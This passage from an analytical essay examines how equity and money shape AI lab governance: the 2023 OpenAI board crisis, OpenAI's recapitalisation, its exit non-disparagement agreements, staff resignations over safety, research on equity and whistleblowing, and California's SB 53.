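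Late on Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the tender offer was back on. Thrive's group would buy up to $1 billion of shares, and conceivably more, from employees and other holders.

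### How staff can overrule a board

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. An engineer who quits alone in protest barely affects the company and loses her unvested shares. If nearly everyone quits, the shares may be worth little anyway, so each employee gives up much less by leaving.

As an invented example, suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if the company survives intact, but $100,000 if most of her colleagues leave. She can take a job at Microsoft that comes with new shares worth $600,000. Leaving costs her $400,000 if nobody else goes, while staying costs her $500,000 if most of the others do. She should therefore leave if she thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that most of her colleagues will.

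| Value of the shares Microsoft offers her | She leaves if the chance that most others leave is above |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | 78% |
| $600,000 | 44% |
| $900,000 | 11% |

Microsoft's offer therefore reassured people who had already decided to leave, and it also meant that each employee could be less sure that the others would go too. The letter then made them more confident by showing how many had signed. Signing was also a small commitment, since the signers didn't have to leave unless the board refused to back down.

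Other companies would also have hired many of them. Murati asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public statement of support so that OpenAI wouldn't lose researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk. Nadella testified that he worried about a mass departure and tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from working for Google or Musk or starting a new company, according to Courthouse News.

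The directors could give in and lose much of their authority, or hold out and perhaps end up running an almost empty company. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But even directors who cared only about the mission had a strong reason to avoid mass resignations, because the staff would probably have gone on building the same kind of AI at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them and no cap on Microsoft's profits.

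Nobody knows how many employees would have gone. Some would have reconsidered when they saw Microsoft's contracts, and a board willing to wait a month might have found that out. But customers and investors would have been leaving in the meantime.

### How much of it was money

The share sale gave staff a large and immediate reason to want Altman back. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion of shares in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. In practice, other holders could sell too, and the sums would have been very unequal because early employees had far more shares than recent ones.

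If the sale had been the main reason for signing, people with little to sell should have been less willing to sign. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff that year, so hundreds of employees probably had little or nothing to sell in December, yet more than nine in ten of all staff signed. The tender offer alone explains this poorly. Fear for their equity as a whole explains it better, since new employees' unvested shares would also lose their value if OpenAI collapsed. But new employees who didn't care about money might also have signed for fear of losing their colleagues and their project, so the signatures alone don't show which motive they had.

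The sworn evidence about motives comes mostly from the company's leaders. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. In his deposition he said he hadn't been concerned that weekend about losing his equity. His lawyer wouldn't let him reveal what it was worth, and he still had a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left. His denial is some evidence against money as his motive, though people rarely admit to that motive. He also had less reason to worry about money than a junior engineer with a mortgage.

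The ordinary signers have said much less, and OpenAI's exit agreements gave those who left a financial reason not to criticise the company. During the crisis, hundreds of them posted hearts in support of Altman and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Some of that was surely loyalty, but the posts also made support for him very visible. By Monday evening fewer than 70 employees hadn't signed, and they would have had to explain themselves to colleagues whether or not they owned shares.

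The board made all of this worse by explaining little. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, and he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". Nadella couldn't get clear answers from them either. The directors already had a 52-page memo that Sutskever had compiled at the outside directors' request, mostly from screenshots Murati gave him, but staff didn't see it. Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would shape the outcome.

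Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it hadn't occurred to him to check Murati's information with the other people it concerned. He hadn't expected staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

So the board asked several hundred people to risk an average of a million dollars or more each, without telling them why. They might have refused even if little money had been at stake, or accepted a loss if the board had given them a good reason. The money probably made the revolt larger and faster, but the available evidence doesn't show whether the revolt would have failed without it.

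The staff solved their assurance problem with the letter in about three days. They kept their jobs, their chief executive and a share sale at an $86 billion valuation, so any harm fell on people outside the company. If the board's independence protected the public, the public lost some of that protection without having a say, which makes the loss an externality.

### What the dismissal had to do with safety

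The board did not describe the dismissal as a safety decision when it announced it. On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that it was not a response to the company's safety practices. Shear, the second interim chief executive, also denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development.

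Later testimony is mostly consistent with this. Toner described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Murati testified that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She called her own concerns "completely management related". In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of consistently lying and of setting his executives against one another.

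Safety was one of the subjects on which directors thought Altman had misled them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a dispute over what he told them about approvals by a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the company's lawyer thought GPT-4 Turbo, released that autumn, needed to go through that board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only second-hand and didn't know whether the model had gone through the board.

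Nobody had proposed halting a dangerous model in November 2023, so the episode doesn't show rich employees blocking a halt. It matters for restraint less directly. A board that can't remove a chief executive it distrusts will struggle to enforce a halt that he opposes, and staff can threaten to quit over a safety decision just as they did over his removal. They might not want to if someone explained the danger to them. OpenAI's managers themselves paused some training in 2026, so a halt is possible when the leadership supports it.

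### Investors name their terms

Investors could pressure OpenAI more easily than its staff could, because each investor could attach conditions to new money without organising anyone else. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Under the reported terms, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert to an ordinary for-profit structure within two years.

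The next round set a shorter deadline for restructuring. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI argued that it had no realistic alternative. In December 2024 it wrote that it once again needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In May 2025, Altman told staff in a letter that capping profits had made sense when it looked as though one effort to build AGI might dominate, but not now that there were many strong companies. Anthropic, for example, gives a trust the power to elect directors but has never capped its investors' returns. Investors who could make unlimited profits there had less reason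 to accept a limit at OpenAI.

This is a serious argument, though OpenAI had a strong interest in making it. The cap hadn't prevented Microsoft from committing billions of dollars. Investors who ask for better terms may still accept worse ones, and SoftBank's terms suggest that it might have done so. It was prepared to let the investment go ahead at $20 billion without the restructuring. Keeping the old structure would have cost OpenAI up to half of the money in that round, though it might also have deterred later investors.

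The additional $20 billion probably sped up AI somewhat. If doubling the round also doubled OpenAI's research compute, its progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast, using the compute exponent of 0.5 from the earlier example. That is roughly an upper bound, because OpenAI had other money to spend and investors could have put some of the $20 billion into its rivals instead.

### What the attorneys general required

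Charity law limited OpenAI's freedom to give the investors what they wanted. Its nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They could have gone to court to stop a change that diverted the nonprofit's assets from their charitable purpose.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with shares in the company but no control over it. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control. Under the new plan, set out in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), the nonprofit would also become a large shareholder. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, which has to consider both its shareholders' interests and a stated mission.

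OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, ending the profit cap and giving investors and staff ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft had about 27 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

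In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several commitments:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, though he can observe its meetings.
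- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The new committee's formal power to stop a release is stronger than anything the 2019 documents spelled out. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people have to run the business and check it. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Staff could also threaten to leave over a committee decision, as they did over a board decision in 2023.

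Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, though a question about antitrust law remained open. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said he would appeal.

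### What the public gave up

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old structure capped the combined returns of all investors and staff at $1 trillion (the real total isn't public), with the nonprofit getting everything above that. Suppose also that the Foundation keeps exactly 26 per cent under the new structure.

| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26 per cent |
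|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation is better off without the cap as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that it is worse off, by $6.4 trillion if the payout is $10 trillion. The warrant would reduce the loss, while selling new shares to other investors would increase it by shrinking the Foundation's percentage.

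OpenAI wrote the profit cap for the case of extreme success. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. People who fear a permanent underclass have the same case in mind. The recapitalisation moved a large part of that possible wealth from a charity meant to benefit humanity to existing shareholders. The exchange would make sense for an ordinary charity, because a secure quarter of a valuable company is worth more than a claim on profits that may never come.

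OpenAI's investors and staff wanted the cap on returns removed and are richer for it, so they were not in a prisoner's dilemma. The labs could have been in one if they had all preferred that every lab cap its returns, and each had given that up only to keep up with the others. There is little sign that they preferred this, because no other leading lab had adopted a cap like OpenAI's.

The recapitalisation is mainly an externality, because any loss would fall on the public, which took no part in the negotiations. The two attorneys general bargained on the public's behalf and won back some control, but not the profit cap. They had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, and they don't have it over a lab that was an ordinary company from the start.

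## Whether shares keep staff silent

The OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in November 2023 did so in public and almost all together, whereas someone who wants to criticise a lab usually has to do it alone. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned if they wouldn't promise to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, were both willing to lose money over their concerns, but their money was at risk for different reasons.

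### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to her article, quoted by Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

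Companies sometimes offer departing employees extra severance pay in return for a promise like this. OpenAI instead offered to let them keep equity they already had. In a 2024 separation agreement, the employee kept the equity units that had vested by the day she left, in return for making the promise and settling any legal claims against the company.

OpenAI pressed people to decide quickly whether to sign. One of its letters allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. OpenAI resisted when one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative warned someone else that not signing could affect her equity. When one former employee found a lawyer and still refused to sign, OpenAI told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, so he might be unable to sell his shares for years. The founding documents of OpenAI's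 holding company, which Sam Altman signed in April 2023, let it choose who could take part in these sales and cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

The agreement's secrecy made it hard for leavers to resist together, and most of them signed. OpenAI could have cancelled one person's shares fairly quietly, but cancelling the shares of everyone who left in a year would probably have caused a scandal and a lawsuit. Leavers who wanted to speak freely therefore had an assurance problem, because refusing was safer if others refused too. But those who had signed weren't allowed to mention the agreement, so a leaver with seven days to decide couldn't find out how many people before her had refused. In 2023, by contrast, employees could see how many colleagues had signed the letter to the board.

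Publicity led OpenAI to change the terms within a week. On 18 May Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents bearing both men's signatures, and Gizmodo observed that this made it harder to believe the leadership hadn't known. OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity and removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from the ban, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

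It is less clear how many people this freed. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was releasing a majority of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a forum that follows AI safety, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Its title comes from the "warrant canary", a company's public statement that it has never received a secret order to hand over customer data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can say so, and readers can guess that those who don't may still be bound.

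The documents are strong evidence that OpenAI used equity to keep former employees quiet. They show little about how much criticism this prevented, because some of the hundreds of people who left may have had nothing bad to say. The public couldn't tell those people from the ones who kept quiet to protect their savings, so even honest praise from a former employee became less informative.

Anthropic has faced a milder version of the same complaint. In 2024 one critic, citing private information, said the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had routinely put such terms in its severance agreements, had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them.

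### What Kokotajlo was willing to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. When he resigned in 2024, he refused to sign, which Time says would have cost him about $2 million in equity. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he said the shares probably made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have been left with about $350,000 out of $2.35 million.

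He told the forum that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets.

A few weeks later, OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity, which implies that he could keep his shares. It may therefore be wrong to cite him as someone who lost $2 million. His refusal is no less impressive, since he couldn't have known about the promise when he refused.

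Staff also stand to lose more money by refusing to stay silent as a lab's valuation rises. If Kokotajlo's shares were worth $2 million when investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, the same shares would have been worth about $7.5 million at the $300 billion valuation of spring 2025, before dilution. An employee who was barely willing to give up the shares at the lower valuation may be unwilling to do so a year later.

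simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work could repay part of his loss, to encourage others to refuse. Someone else in the discussion preferred to pay for a legal challenge, because a court ruling would also help leavers who had never heard of the fund. Both ideas make sense if the obstacle is a contract. They would be less useful to a critic whose shares lose value because investors believe her.

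Kokotajlo did go on to criticise the labs. According to Time, he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. In September 2026 he warned about his former employer and Anthropic on Joe Rogan's podcast.

### Coxon's resignation and Thomas's promise

Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview with Axios reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

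There is no public figure for what Coxon gave up. For comparison, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) describes the highest stock pay of any tech start-up in history. If his equity at Anthropic was worth $1.5 million a year, two more months of work would have brought him $750,000. Someone who had already decided to leave and cared mainly about money would have waited until November.

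Coxon lost unvested equity because he left, and he would have lost the same amount if he had left quietly. Kokotajlo had already earned the shares he put at risk, and he could have kept them by agreeing to stay quiet. His case is therefore better evidence of how much someone will give up to be able to criticise a lab.

Coxon also had some financial interest, because he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He warned about the whole industry, and an industry-wide slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable. A scandal at Anthropic alone might help OpenAI, but he didn't allege one. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later, and that fear of OpenAI and China could become an excuse for going ahead.

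His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that it is true, since sincere people can be wrong about AI. The resignation also can't show how many others share his fears but are waiting for their shares to vest. Mills mentions researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

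The day Coxon resigned, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted on X that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" to add 1 per cent to the chance of survival. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes Thomas. Coxon's post also set off a wider response among his colleagues.

Thomas may well mean it, but nobody can sell him that 1 per cent, so he could make the offer without losing any money. Saying it may also win him respect among colleagues who share his worry. Coxon had to give something up, which people who only claimed to be afraid would be less likely to do.

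If Thomas held the average Anthropic employee's $44 million, he would have to value survival at $4.4 billion or more to make the trade in his statement. If most of his colleagues felt the same way, and their work together added more than 1 per cent to the risk of extinction, they would all be better off stopping together. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, endangering themselves as well as outsiders.

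But his statement doesn't imply that he should leave. If one worker adds one in a million to the risk, as in the invented example at the start, someone who values survival at $4.4 billion should pay only $4,400 to remove her contribution. Thomas also works on safety, so he may believe that he lowers the risk by staying. So he can be sincere and still keep his job and shares.

### Four effects of equity

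Equity can affect what staff say and do by attracting people who care about money, making leaving costly, making criticism costly and changing what its holders believe. Most of the evidence so far is about the first two. For example, Anthropic's option holders risked losing about $46 billion in unvested gains if they left. According to Newser, OpenAI dropped its six-month wait before equity starts to vest, so a new employee with doubts can leave in the first six months and still keep some equity.

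Criticising the company can lose an employee money even if the company makes no threats. If an employee with an average shareholding gave a warning that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, she would lose about $440,000, and the staff as a whole would lose about $2.3 billion. Her colleagues, whom she sees regularly, would have a strong reason to wish she had kept quiet.

Leaving a lab doesn't end this conflict of interest. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that vested equity he couldn't sell was a huge proportion of his net worth and that he was stressing about what would happen to it. He still spoke openly about the weak finances of AI labs.

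If shares changed what employees believe, that would be harder to notice than any of this. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but says nothing knows that she is keeping quiet, whereas one whose shares have made her more optimistic about the model can say exactly what she thinks and still mislead people.

### Whether owning shares changes beliefs

People who buy shares differ from people who don't, so a survey of shareholders can't show how owning shares affects their views. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by assigning assets at random. Before Israel's March 2015 election, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters and gave 1,036 of them Israeli or Palestinian shares, funds that tracked a stock index, or vouchers to buy such funds. The other 309 got nothing. The assets were worth $50 or $100 at the start, and participants could trade up to a tenth of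 their holdings each week. If they didn't enter a decision, they lost the part they could have traded, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

Israel's left and right disagree mainly about the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left is more willing to make concessions for peace. Among those assigned assets, 30.9 per cent voted for the left, compared with 24.8 per cent of the control group, and 31.2 per cent voted for the right, compared with 35.8 per cent. The left's gain is fairly solid statistically (p = 0.011 with controls), but the right's loss is less so (p = 0.066).

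Financial self-interest could have explained this, because moves towards peace tend to raise share prices. To test that, Jha and Shayo had a third of the asset group give up all their assigned assets just before the election. The effect was at least as strong among these people, even though they no longer had shares to protect. Participants who had been assigned assets also became more willing to accept painful concessions and expected peace to bring larger economic benefits. The change in voting intentions was still there a year later.

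The participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. Jha and Shayo asked the political questions in separate surveys and never told people that the two were connected. When they asked participants what the study was about, one mentioned the election and seven mentioned some other link to politics.

This is good evidence that owning even a small amount of shares can change people's political views, and that the change can outlast the shares. AI labs pay staff in shares worth thousands of times more than those in the experiment, so an effect on their views is plausible. But the measured effect shouldn't be scaled up to match. In the experiment, $50 worked almost as well as $100, which suggests that people's views changed because they paid attention to the market, not because of the amount at stake. Lab employees already think about AI all day, so they may have less to learn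 from following a share price.

AI shares may also influence their owners in a different direction. Most of the assets were shares in banks and telecom companies or in broad indices, which do better in peacetime, and their owners became more supportive of peace. Jha and Shayo say they would expect a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. Shares in Anthropic gain value if Anthropic builds better models and sells them sooner. Owning them might make an employee worry more about regulation than about an accident, though a serious accident could also ruin the company. Nobody has tested this by assigning AI shares at random. Such a test would be cheap to run with the public but probably impossible with lab staff.

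### Whether options buy silence about misconduct

The closest evidence on silence comes from accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines the stock options that companies accused of misleading investors gave to ordinary employees. Such companies have a reason to grant options generously. Their share price usually falls when a fraud comes out, so an employee with options loses money by exposing it.

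The sample covers 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. From the start of the misreporting until its discovery, the companies gave ordinary staff options worth on average 2.49 per cent of all their shares, against 1.62 per cent at comparison companies. They also gave more than they did in other years. Fortune (2017) reports a 14 per cent increase during the alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that gave staff more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

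Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage whistleblowing. But companies didn't grant options at random, and a fast-growing company might both grant more options and be more tempted to exaggerate its profits. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

Options may also make employees more likely to take part in misconduct, a different problem from silence. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that earnings management (efforts to make profits look better) rose with ordinary employees' option pay. Companies did this by changing how they ran the business, for instance by delaying spending, rather than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely.

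In theory, shares could also encourage staff to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that a long-term shareholder should want someone to stop a fraud before it grows, but it also cites studies by Call and colleagues and others in which stock pay reduced whistleblowing. An AI lab employee who can't sell her shares for years might report a dangerous model to her manager because an accident would sharply reduce their value, but the shares would also give her a reason not to tell the newspapers.

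The comparison with AI labs is weakest on the share price. Exposing a fraud reveals that a company is worth less than investors thought. A warning that AI is dangerous doesn't obviously do that, and some investors may take it as a sign of how powerful the product is. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day, and ten weeks later Anthropic listed at around $1.5 trillion. The company might have been worth more without his warning, but the warning clearly didn't ruin his former colleagues. Criticism probably costs shareholders much more if it leads a government or the lab itself to stop a model.

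### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed reducing the conflict of interest by paying cash instead of equity to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Labs pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including these people, so their own shares will probably lose value if they decide against a model.

One objection to replacing equity with cash was the cost. A participant in the discussion estimated that a mid-level researcher at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. But only a few employees evaluate risks, and replacing it for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, a trivial sum for a company like Anthropic.

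Another objection is that a warning from an evaluator with shares is more convincing because it costs her money. Her colleagues may also trust her more if she is paid as they are, and be less likely to see her as an outsider sent to stop their work. The person who raised this objection still favoured cash. Scholl replied that a lab should act on the estimated risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she lost by speaking up. He is right about how a lab ought to work, but in practice the evaluator may have to persuade several hundred people who all have shares.

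A more serious problem is how fast the shares have risen in value. An evaluator who chose $100,000 in cash over Anthropic shares in 2023 would have missed out on about $23 million by August 2026, by Exame's estimate. Few people would accept cash instead of shares after seeing their colleagues get rich, so labs might end up with weaker evaluators. This should matter less now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because the company could pay evaluators in cash and leave them free to buy a broad index fund.

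It is also unclear who counts as an evaluator. The chief executive can overrule any evaluator and usually owns far more shares. Paying evaluators in cash wouldn't remove every pressure either. They can still fear for their jobs, and participants in Jha and Shayo's study kept their new views after giving up their assets.

There is no public sign that a frontier lab has adopted Scholl's proposal. In September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei pledged to give outside safety evaluators early access to their companies' systems. These evaluators don't have to own shares in the lab they assess, though they may depend on it for access and future work.

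An individual can also refuse equity. One Anthropic employee said he had thought fairly seriously about irrevocably committing all of his to donations, or never taking possession of it, mainly so that the company would have an employee whom nobody could suspect of being biased by shares. He decided against it because he wanted to direct the money to good causes and didn't think the shares affected his decisions much. He said he didn't notice them influencing him at all when he argued for things that would cost Anthropic money, and he thought his friends, his social circle and his secure, high-status job biased him far more. He pledged half of his equity to charity, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

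Another participant answered that people often don't know what influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to take his word. He also acknowledged that donating the money doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who wants to fund charities with Anthropic shares still wants Anthropic to succeed.

A newer employee, whom Anthropic hired to work on Claude's character, gave more personal reasons for accepting equity when Scholl questioned him. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would do much to remove it. But he also wanted security, freedom in his later career, and enough money to help his family and perhaps have children. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation changed. If he ever does have the power to stop a dangerous model, though, he will probably have far more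 money to lose by then.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the largest AI models. A company may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as one involving a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The protected employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

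The act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees something alarming while working on a different part of the model has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees, but only if they have reason to believe the company is breaking a law or regulation. Neither law gives much protection to someone who goes to the press or posts on X.

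Both Kokotajlo and Coxon wanted to speak to the public, so SB 53 would have done little for either of them. If the law had been in force in 2024 and had covered Kokotajlo's job, OpenAI couldn't have used its exit agreement to keep him from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but the company could still have asked him not to criticise it in public. Coxon had no breach to report, since he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety.

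US securities law protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report fraud against shareholders. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whistleblowers can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. A report that led to a $100 million penalty could earn an employee $10 million to $30 million, enough to make up for a large fall in the value of her shares. But a lab that tells investors its models might be dangerous, and then builds them, hasn't necessarily defrauded anyone.

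These laws can stop a company from taking away a critic's equity, but they don't compensate her if her shares lose value because of what she revealed. Protection for public warnings, which Kokotajlo and his co-signers asked for in 2024, wouldn't change that. An employee who persuades a regulator to halt her lab's best model will lose money on her shares even if no one retaliates against her.

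## Anthropic: a safety-minded lab that made its staff rich

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to several former employees, some of whom said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter.

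Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By the time it went public in November 2026, each founder owned shares worth about $20 billion. Its history is a good test of whether people who start out worried about AI stay willing to hold it back as they get rich.

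### What the shares were worth

In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 per cent of the shares held by anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that the price reflected a valuation of $61.5 billion. In a much larger tender offer in April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At the listing price the same shares would have been worth $14.9 billion.

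On 30 June 2026 outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The shares had no market price yet, so this figure depends on an estimate of their value that day. By the end of September the paper value had grown to $119 billion.

Most of this wealth still depended on the share price after the listing. Until the company reported its 2026 results, the staged limits on selling meant that an employee deciding whether to support delaying a model would have had at least 90 per cent of her holdings at stake.

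News reports of Anthropic's market value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different shares. A "fully diluted" value includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those staff will get from their options. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the value at the end of the first day both with and without these shares. The other values in the right-hand column use the same share count at different prices.

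| Share price on 19 November 2026 | Value including promised shares | Value of issued shares only |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | about $1.5 trillion | about $1.08 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | about $2 trillion | about $1.46 trillion |
| $97.17 (close) | about $1.75 trillion | about $1.27 trillion |

Nolan wrote nine days later that the company's value had slipped from about $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion. The first figure includes promised shares, but the second probably doesn't. Counting only issued shares in both, the fall would be only about a fifth.

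### Whether money changed who joined

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so at least four out of five current employees joined after 2024. Most of them came when the company was already worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and had begun to let people cash out.

This doesn't show that the newcomers came for the money. A company whose revenue grows more than tenfold in a year needs salespeople, lawyers and engineers, and it could recruit few of them from the small movement of people worried about AI. Some newcomers may also have joined because AI had become more frightening. But if the early staff were unusually willing to give up money for safety, they are now a small minority.

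Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the pay, according to a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios. The interview question about the stock going to zero suggests that at least one interviewer had the same worry. The question is a weak test, because an applicant who would hate to lose her shares can easily guess what the interviewer wants to hear, and some applicants pay for coaching. A binding pledge to give away part of her equity would reveal more, because it would cost her money.

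In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its mission as an advantage in hiring. It also warns that competition, the loss of senior people or very fast growth could pull it away from the mission and damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision and was trying to get AI companies to compete on safety.

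Money has probably changed who works at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. The changes in the company's promises are easier to see.

### The promise to pause

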